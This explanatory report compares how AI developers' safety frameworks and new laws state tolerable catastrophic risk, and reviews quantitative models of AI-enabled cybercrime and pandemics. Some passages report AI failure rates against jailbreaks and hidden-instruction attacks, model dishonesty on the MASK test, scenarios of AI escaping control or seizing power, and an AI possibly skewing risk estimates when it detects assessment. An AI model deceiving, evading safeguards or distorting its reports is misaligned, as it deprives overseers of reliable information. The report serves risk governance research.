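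A stronger objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to compare it with such a limit. Banks had the same problem estimating rare operational losses, and their 99.9% figures gave a false impression of precision. But this uncertainty also affects verbal ratings, because an assessor who cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 50 has no firm basis for calling it "low", unless the word covers both. Anthropic could publish the range of probabilities its staff mean by each word without committing to a limit, and METR could then state how far its own estimate differs.

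## What other developers' frameworks and the law require

Like Anthropic, the other leading developers promise to keep risk acceptable but don't state a probability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, describes their purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two numerical limits until 2026, but they applied to answers on tests. New laws in California and New York quantify the severity of a catastrophe but not its probability.

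### What triggers a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the High threshold as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the Critical threshold as the ability to open up unprecedented new ones. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, if a model is rated High for biology or cyberattacks, OpenAI must secure it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models and promised to halt development at that level until it had.

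OpenAI's earlier framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI added in 2026 to satisfy regulators in California and the EU, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be severe only under the newer document. That document sorts capabilities into three tiers for each main risk except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI considers its approach exploratory. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above "acceptable" levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company estimates the probability of harm for three of its four risk categories, but it does not publish the probability it would accept or the period its estimates cover.

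Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, from September 2025, the company considers stronger security and reviews a safety case before release when a model reaches a "critical capability level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind for linking these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. Google DeepMind states that it has no explicit risk acceptance criteria for misalignment. The framework's previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, but version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

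Meta's 2025 framework starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that makes an attack possible may not meet this test if a competitor's model already does the same. Google DeepMind also allows comparisons with competitors when it decides whether to deploy. Both companies thus rely partly on marginal risk, as Anthropic's policy also permits.

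### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's thresholds can still lead it to pause training. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. However, OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold alone may not have caused the pause.

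"Cannot rule out" refers to confidence in an estimate. Suppose OpenAI's staff are 90% sure that a model is below the Critical threshold. They can rule out Critical capability if the standard is 80% confidence, but not if it is 99%. OpenAI has not published a standard. Its approach is cautious because doubt leads to more safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how much doubt is enough to trigger them. The confidence also concerns what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to suffer harm.

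In September OpenAI extended its safety documentation to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities emerge at each stage and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

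The guidelines are more specific about who can stop a run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the main checks:

- someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk, and the team must respond
- senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run
- training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time
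- if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run at once

The guidelines, as reported, do not specify how much risk should lead a reviewer to veto. In practice the most cautious reviewer sets the tolerance, which could change when that person leaves. Numbers would show how far the dissenter and the training team disagree, as with outside reviews of Anthropic's reports.

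### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment in its August 2025 framework. For misuse, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally. xAI (2025) kept both limits in the December edition.

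xAI's limit of "1 in 20" refers to questions on a test. A reader could easily mistake it for a 95% quantile level, which refers to outcomes over a period, such as years with and without a catastrophe. The probability of harm also depends on how often people try to get past the safeguards and what they could do with the answers.

Repeated attempts alone can make an enormous difference. The August framework lists five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which xAI restricts help. Suppose that an attacker needs one answer for each step, that each query has a 5% chance of getting through, and that the chances are independent. With one query per step, the chance of getting all five answers is

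0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

With 50 differently worded queries per step, it is

(1 − 0.95⁵⁰)⁵ ≈ 67%

The failure rate on the test is the same in both cases. Treating attempts as independent is unrealistic, because a filter that blocks a topic will block most rewordings, and xAI might notice and ban someone who keeps trying. But an attacker who finds one reliable way around the filter may need only five queries. Even with all five answers, the attacker would have to make and use the weapon.

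The misuse limit also did not specify how confident xAI had to be in its estimate of the rate, and xAI did not commit to a number of queries. As in the reactor simulations, if the model answered none of 59 queries, xAI would have just over 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. A larger test would give a more precise estimate, but only for queries like those in the test.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows how much a failure rate depends on the test:

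| Test of Grok 4.20 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a chat | 0% |
| The same requests with a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safeguards) | 1% |
| Malicious tasks for the model to carry out as an agent | 30% |
| Attacks through instructions hidden in material the model reads | 33% |
| Dishonesty on MASK | 27% |

The model met the MASK limit, as its predecessor Grok 4 had with 43%. On the malicious tasks, it failed six times as often as the limit of 1 in 20 would have allowed, but that limit did not cover those tasks. For restricted queries, which the limit did cover, the system card gives no figure, only a statement that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests.

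*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls both thresholds nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. It also criticises xAI for arguing that the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit contained no exception for a model's intended use. The criticism of the thresholds goes slightly too far. A limit on answers to dangerous questions is a reasonable target for a filter, and an outsider could check it if xAI published the results, but it can't show that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

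In June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both numbers. The new framework refers to acceptance criteria, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures for them and no reason for the change. The company has since become SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.5 in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on a test variant called "MASK-Rectified". A new version of a test can make the same percentage easier or harder to achieve, so a limit on a failure rate, unlike a limit on deaths per year, needs revising whenever the test changes.

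### Scoring the frameworks

The researchers behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in December 2025. Five of the criteria concern risk tolerance. Three ask how precisely the company defines it, and the other two ask whether the company consulted the public or regulators, and whether it justified accepting more risk than other industries do. The scores for the four developers in this section were:

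| Developer | Maximum risk described at least in words | Probability included | Severity and probability both in numbers | Total for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Meta's total score of 22% was the highest of the twelve. xAI earned its 50% for a severity figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but it gave no such figure for loss of control. None of the twelve scored above zero for a fully numerical tolerance.

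To earn full marks, a company would have to state the severity and probability of every risk and use a structured process for public input. If it accepted more risk than the nuclear or aviation industries, it would have to show that the benefits outweighed the extra risk, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. To meet a separate criterion, it would have to show, with a quantified level of confidence, that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. This is estimate confidence, which developers' frameworks almost never quantify.

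The criteria do not require a risk tolerance to specify a time period, and they describe the ideal tolerance as a "product" of severity and probability. Taken literally, that is an expected harm, which does not distinguish likely small harms from unlikely catastrophes. Anthropic's report has the same problem. The researchers also score whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company that openly tolerated a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths could score well.

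The study's assessment of xAI may have been harsh in one respect. The study reports that no company sets measurable limits for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, yet xAI's limit of 1 in 20 was close to that. xAI might have failed the criterion because it did not tie the limit to a particular level of capability.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time, but the Act still applies to it.

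The Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to decide in advance which risks it will accept. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. The signatory must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may proceed with development or release only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, though it does not face the fixed recovery deadlines that apply to insurers.

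Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words. Both "moderate" and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros would qualify. A developer could therefore adopt a numerical tolerance under the Code today, but it does not have to.

The decision must include a safety margin that allows for the possibilities that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that attackers get around the safeguards. In METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based largely on the Code, the margin depends on how uncertain the assessment is.

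If the risk tolerance were 1 in 10,000 a year and the true risk could plausibly be five times the estimate, the estimate would have to be below 1 in 50,000. A margin is harder to check when the limit is a description of a capability. For example, OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, which builds in a margin of unknown size.

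General wording also makes companies hard to compare. The passages on accepting residual risk in OpenAI's document and xAI's June framework include identical sentences about reviewing risk tiers and adding "appropriate safety margins", but of the two companies, only OpenAI publishes its tiers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer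 or user.

The law doesn't specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material", so one company's lawyers could draw the line at 1 in 20 a year and another's at 1 in 10,000. The severity threshold applies to each incident separately, so ten attacks that each killed 40 people would all fall below it, whereas an insurer's annual loss would include all ten.

SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds, and it could discourage precise ones. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. A regulator can prove a breach of a 1 in 20 limit with one set of test results, but a breach of a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to prove. This may be one reason for xAI's change in June, although the company kept its numbers in the December edition, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. A regulator could remove the incentive to be vague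 by requiring every developer to state a number.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As first passed, it covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law's definitions close to California's, changing the threshold for people harmed to more than 50. Like "material", "unreasonable" doesn't specify a probability, but the ban would have made whether a developer could release a model depend directly on the size of the risk, and courts could have clarified the term over time. The amended law puts its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers and banks.

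### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies that contains voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of SpaceXAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

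None of these steps sets a limit on risk. If a company had never stated its risk tolerance, auditors could check that it ran its tests, reported the results honestly and got approval from the right people, but not whether the risk was within its tolerance. The standards due in January could require a stated tolerance and an independent review of the risk estimate compared with it, or cover only procedures.

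### The elements each document states

| Document | Severity | Limit on probability | Period | Estimate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Acceptable" | None | Safety margin without a figure |
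| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | "Severe harm" | None | None | None |
| Meta (2025) | Outcomes described in words | None | None | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | None, but two limits on test failure rates | None | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | "Acceptable" | None | Safety margin without a figure |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Developer sets its own criteria | None | Safety margin without a figure |
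| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | None | None |
| White House accord, steps announced by December 2026 | None | None | None | None |

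## Estimating AI risk as a distribution: models of misuse and accident

To check an AI model against a quantile limit, an assessor needs a distribution of the harm it might cause, or at least the probability that harm exceeds one stated amount. Insurers can start from records of past claims, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues also report limited use of established risk analysis methods on frontier AI. Some researchers have begun to build distributions of harm from AI, starting with cybercrime, where some data exist.

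### A model of ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing secrets. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept realistic combinations that had been common in the past or in which AI seemed likely to help the attacker. Many of the researchers work for SaferAI, the non-profit that scored developers' frameworks.

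Their worked example covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. A criminal group breaks in through a flaw in a company's web application, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The yearly harm is

attacking groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help. For the probability of success, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The group must succeed at every step, and each probability assumes that it has succeeded at the one before:

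0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

The first number is the chance of breaking in, the second the chance of running malicious code once inside, and the last the chance of encrypting the data and defeating the backups. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, because roughly 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, about $165,000 in ransom. With ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year, the total is

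10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, they scaled up the ransom income to cover all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled harm.

### From test scores to crime

Murray and colleagues next estimated how each quantity changes as AI improves, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers picked five tasks from each and ranked them by difficulty. For each task, experts imagined criminals with unrestricted access to an AI that could complete that task and all the easier ones, then estimated quantities such as how many groups would attack.

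The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates for the ransomware example. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their differences online and revised their figures. This process took so much time that the researchers simulated the experts for the other eight scenarios by prompting Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware example to compare them with the humans.

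Finally, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values and repeated this 100,000 times. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave these results:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
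| Probability of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total yearly harm | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 200 |

The most likely total was $103 million. For an AI that could complete the hardest tasks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The first four ratios nearly explain the last. If the quantities vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution, the ratio for their product is

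exp(√(ln²16 + ln²8 + ln²34 + ln²7)) ≈ 200

If all four instead rose and fell together, the ratio would be 16 × 8 × 34 × 7, or about 30,000. The close match suggests that the simulated quantities varied almost independently. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, doubt that this is realistic, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because ten quantities have 45 pairwise correlations to estimate. Murray and colleagues capture some of the dependence by tying every quantity to a benchmark score and using a single expert's values in each draw.

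### A range for the average year

The range behind the $1.75 billion figure describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm. The 95% is the level of confidence in that estimate, not a quantile of yearly harm, so the figure isn't a 95% VaR, though it looks like one. To find the loss in a bad year, an analyst would also need to know how much harm varies from year to year.

In the example without AI, about 128 attacks succeed in an average year. If they were independent and cost the same, the 99.5% VaR would be about 157 attacks, or $126 million, which is only 23% above the average. Real attacks are not independent, because one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies at once. The model does not include how often that happens. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage probably has a heavy tail and that separate estimates of the tail would help. They add that decision-makers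 may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount, which is what a quantile limit requires.

The estimate is also of limited use in deciding whether to release a particular model. It assumes that criminals already have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defenders do not respond with new measures, whereas a developer would need to know how much harm its own release adds after safeguards. The average attack in this example also costs under $1 million, less than a thousandth of the damage threshold in California's law. The two scenarios about sabotage of critical infrastructure come closer to that threshold.

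### Where the experts disagreed

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these quantities makes the gaps much larger. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the estimate of total harm would be 0.3³, or about one thirty-seventh, of the humans' estimate. The actual gap in the estimated increase in harm could exceed a factor of ten.

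The nine human experts also differed most about quantities, especially for the harder tasks. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the same expert's estimate for criminals without it. Experts did not consistently give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some of them were therefore probably overconfident, although the group could also be wrong.

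For seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm. It lowered the harm for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that clumsy AI tools would get in skilled hackers' way, and partly to the ranges they gave. The model calculates the average of many quantities as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

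Suppose that damage without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $10 million, with an average of about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert estimating damage with AI raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $0.9 million to $1.3 million, the average falls to $1.1 million. AI then appears to have halved the damage because the expert's range leaves out the tail.

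Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. That is reasonable where two scenarios differ greatly and the same experts assessed both. But the narrow ranges may have reversed the sign of a comparison, so relative results also need checking.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

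In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to cover many more kinds of harm in less detail. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to calculate the frequency of core damage. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

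Assessors instead work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. For each item they write scenarios that lead step by step to harm, and estimate the probability of each step given the one before. For example, they might put the chance that a dangerous capability exists at 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it at 2%, and the chance that the misuse causes serious harm at 1%. The result is

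0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

Assessors then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity levels, the highest of which is a global catastrophe. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. The top band runs from certainty to about 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The seven bands in between cover eleven factors of ten, so some must be very wide. If a risk tolerance fell in the middle of a band, an assessor could not tell whether a scenario in that band met it.

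When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team keeps the highest remaining estimate. The summary for each group of scenarios also shows only the highest risk. Using the highest value guards against underestimating a single scenario, but it does not give the total risk. If 20 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the highest risk is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 50.

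### Pandemics and loss of control

Some estimates for biological misuse come closer to the form of a quantile limit because they give a probability for a given severity and period. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That chance would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but would fall to 0.4% if a package of safeguards were also in place. At 1.5%, a limit of 100,000 deaths would hold at a quantile level of 98.5%, well short of the European insurers' 99.5%.

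However, a median does not show how much the experts disagreed, and nobody can compare it with a series of past epidemics of this kind. It also does not isolate the contribution of one developer's model.

There is even less evidence for estimating the risk of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has no historical analogues from which to map the possible scenarios. The best-known stepwise estimate dates from 2021, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities, including the chance that people will deploy misaligned systems and the chance that such systems will seize power. He got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised the estimate to above 10%. Reviewers who estimated the same steps got totals from far below 1% to more than 75%. Breaking the estimate into steps showed where people disagreed but did little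 to reduce the disagreement.

### Scoring the experts

In other fields, researchers can test experts by asking them questions with known answers. The statistician Roger Cooke and colleagues have done this in dozens of studies, and found that most experts' ranges miss the truth far more often than they should. Combining experts' estimates according to their scores usually helps. The nine cybersecurity experts did not have to pass such a test, and Murray and colleagues measured how much they agreed with one another, not how accurate they were.

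Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Most participants in the biosecurity survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a 2025 test showed that OpenAI's o3 model already did. By the participants' own reasoning, the yearly risk without new safeguards was therefore 1.5%, not 0.3%.

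These results concern what AI can do, not how much harm follows. People who underestimate AI's abilities could still overestimate how many criminals will use it or how much damage will result. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that nobody has been able to validate models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. An AI used to simulate experts might also distort its estimates of AI risk if it detects that it is being assessed.

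### How quickly the estimates age

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Ten months later, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so the estimates for "current" AI were already out of date. The estimate for the upper setting, an AI that completes the hardest chosen tasks, stays applicable for longer. But once several models reach that setting, they all receive the same estimate, however much they differ.

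Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how much AI helps criminals with some steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and found none that adequately tested social engineering, which means manipulating people. They used Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, mainly because it includes cryptography tasks that might indicate how well criminals can encrypt a victim's files.

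Crime also changes quickly. According to the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. As criminals use AI more, data on attacks without it will become harder to find, which will make AI's effect harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating a risk model whenever an important assumption fails, such as after the release of a much more capable AI, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

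### The case for publishing rough numbers

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an essay from SaferAI, argues that a developer already accepts some level of risk when it chooses a capability threshold. Publishing an estimate makes that choice visible. One person may accept a 5% chance of a million deaths while another does not, and no capability test can settle their disagreement. The essay cites nuclear power, where early estimates were poor but improved under outside scrutiny.

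Nuclear history suggests that a risk model can help identify real weaknesses even when its totals are unreliable. A 1978 review found that the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had greatly understated its uncertainty, but the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which played a part in the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Nuclear engineers could then improve their figures with many years of failure records from similar equipment. AI developers have less chance to do this because they replace their models every few months.

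Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff and Wisakanto, are more cautious than the essay. Many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only the scenarios somebody thought to include. A lower bound can show that an AI model's risk exceeds a limit, but not that it falls below one. Some workshop participants also doubted that more detailed risk models were worthwhile when the data were so poor. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several risk models built on different assumptions. If all of them rank the same safeguard first, a developer has a good reason to adopt it, even when the models' estimates of total harm differ widely. But risk models that rely on the same experts or data can share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

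### Measurement and judgement

The parts of a misuse model vary greatly in how much evidence supports them:

| Part of the model | What analysts can measure now | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on fixed tasks, and how much AI helps novices in controlled trials | Whether the result carries over to real attacks |
| Attackers and attempts | Known groups and detected attacks | Hidden groups, failed attempts and newcomers whom AI attracts |
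| Success at each step | Results of trials and some incident reports | Steps that nobody can realistically test, such as espionage by a state |
| Damage | Ransom payments and surveys of victims | The size and frequency of the largest losses |
| Safeguards | How often testers get past them | How hard real attackers will try |
| Coverage | Whether the model includes known kinds of attack | How much risk comes from scenarios nobody has listed |

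For loss of control, analysts can measure some capabilities and test safeguards in simulations, but nearly everything else belongs in the last column.

In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI accepts that the first risk models must rely heavily on experts, but expects evaluations and trials to replace some of their estimates. Suppose experts think an AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a test network from 10% to 30%. Researchers could give 200 novices the task, half of them with the AI. If 60 of the 100 with the AI succeeded, against 10 of the others, the experts' 30% estimate would clearly be too low. A trial like this can correct one factor in the multiplication within weeks, but it cannot show how many criminals will try or how bad the worst year will be.

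## Which lessons carry over from capital rules to AI deployment

Quantile limits worked best where losses came often enough to count, money could make them good, and a supervisor could act on the result. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Nuclear power and aviation do not meet all of them either, yet their regulators still state numbers. The table compares the cases on five points:

| Case | Can money make good the loss? | Who bears losses beyond the limit? | Data on severe losses | Can experience test the number? | Who enforces it? |
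|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European insurance | Mostly | Policyholders | Decades of records, but few crises | Very slowly, with one result a year | Supervisors, with fixed deadlines |
| Bank trading | Yes | Creditors, and sometimes taxpayers | Daily prices, but few crises | Yes, for one-day losses at 99% | Supervisors, through the capital multiplier |
| Bank operational losses | Mostly | Creditors, and sometimes taxpayers | 10 to 15 years, with few large losses | No | Supervisors, until they dropped the models |
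| Nuclear power | Not deaths | People near the plant | Failure records for parts, and a few accidents | Roughly, for all reactors together | Regulators, through licences |
| Aviation | Not deaths | Passengers and crew | Failure records for parts, and millions of flights | For the whole fleet, but not for each kind of failure | Regulators, through certification |
| Frontier AI | Not deaths | Potentially anyone | Some for cybercrime, none for catastrophes | Not for catastrophes | Mostly the developers themselves |

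### Paying for a loss and preventing it

An insurer's 99.5% limit determines who pays for storm damage but doesn't make storms less likely. The insurer covers losses up to the limit from its own funds, and policyholders may bear the rest. A limit on AI deployment would have to cap the probability of the harm itself, as nuclear and aviation limits do. Even purely economic harm may far exceed the developer's funds. A company worth $100 billion can pay for at most 1% of $10 trillion in damage.

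Ziosi and colleagues list "risk bearing capacity" among the established ways to set a limit. It is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This approach suits an insurer, whose customers depend on its stability, but is a poor fit for an AI developer because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, including many who never used its models.

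The capital rules are more useful as a record of what happens when firms calculate their own risk. Supervisors could test the banks' daily 99% figure, but it had little to do with the losses that ruined banks. Nobody could test the 99.9% figure for operational losses, which was extreme enough to be relevant. Catastrophic AI risk most resembles operational risk, because both have few relevant losses and a heavy tail, both are often assessed by experts who work for the firm, and estimates of both can differ by a factor of ten or more. Nuclear and aviation regulators also use probabilities that they cannot confirm directly, but they can rely on engineering safeguards and long records of how often parts fail. AI developers could adopt similar safeguards, but they don't have comparable records.

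Capital rules usually let a supervisor act before an insurer fails, and this advantage carries over to AI deployment. A limit on estimated AI risk could prompt action before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. But this only works if someone outside the company sees the estimate and has the power to respond.

### Reasons to state a number

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm people actually want to avoid. Risk thresholds also set the standard before the commercial decision, by which time the developer has spent heavily on the model and has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. If the developer has already published a limit, it must either defend an estimate below that limit or change the limit openly. JPMorgan raised its trading limit in 2012 while in breach of it, but investigators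 could later see when and by how much.

A company that doesn't state a risk limit still has one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this point about Google DeepMind, which cites the immaturity of risk assessment but will still operate with some tolerance. If a company releases a model that its staff privately think has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but would hold back one at 1 in 100, its tolerance lies between the two, and the company can change that limit more easily if it isn't written down.

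Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examine five developers' frameworks as they stood in early 2025. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, though it represents only its authors' views. They find that none of the frameworks states how much risk the company would accept after safeguards, or includes a process for estimating it. They want developers to publish

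- the total risk they expect to create
- the reliability of their safeguards
- the rates at which tests miss dangerous abilities or raise false alarms
- the remaining risk they would accept
- the reasoning behind each figure

Collman and colleagues expect honest figures to show that developers should stop. A reader who expects the opposite has just as much reason to want the figures. Collman and colleagues also anticipate the objection that critics would call any published number wrong, and reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing it.

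Stating risk as a number can reveal disagreements that a verbal rating would hide. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could cause human extinction above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A month earlier, the company had rated the risk from misalignment in its models as "low". Both could be right, since the rating covers only Anthropic's models. But a reader can't tell how far the two views differ without a probability, a period and a scope for each.

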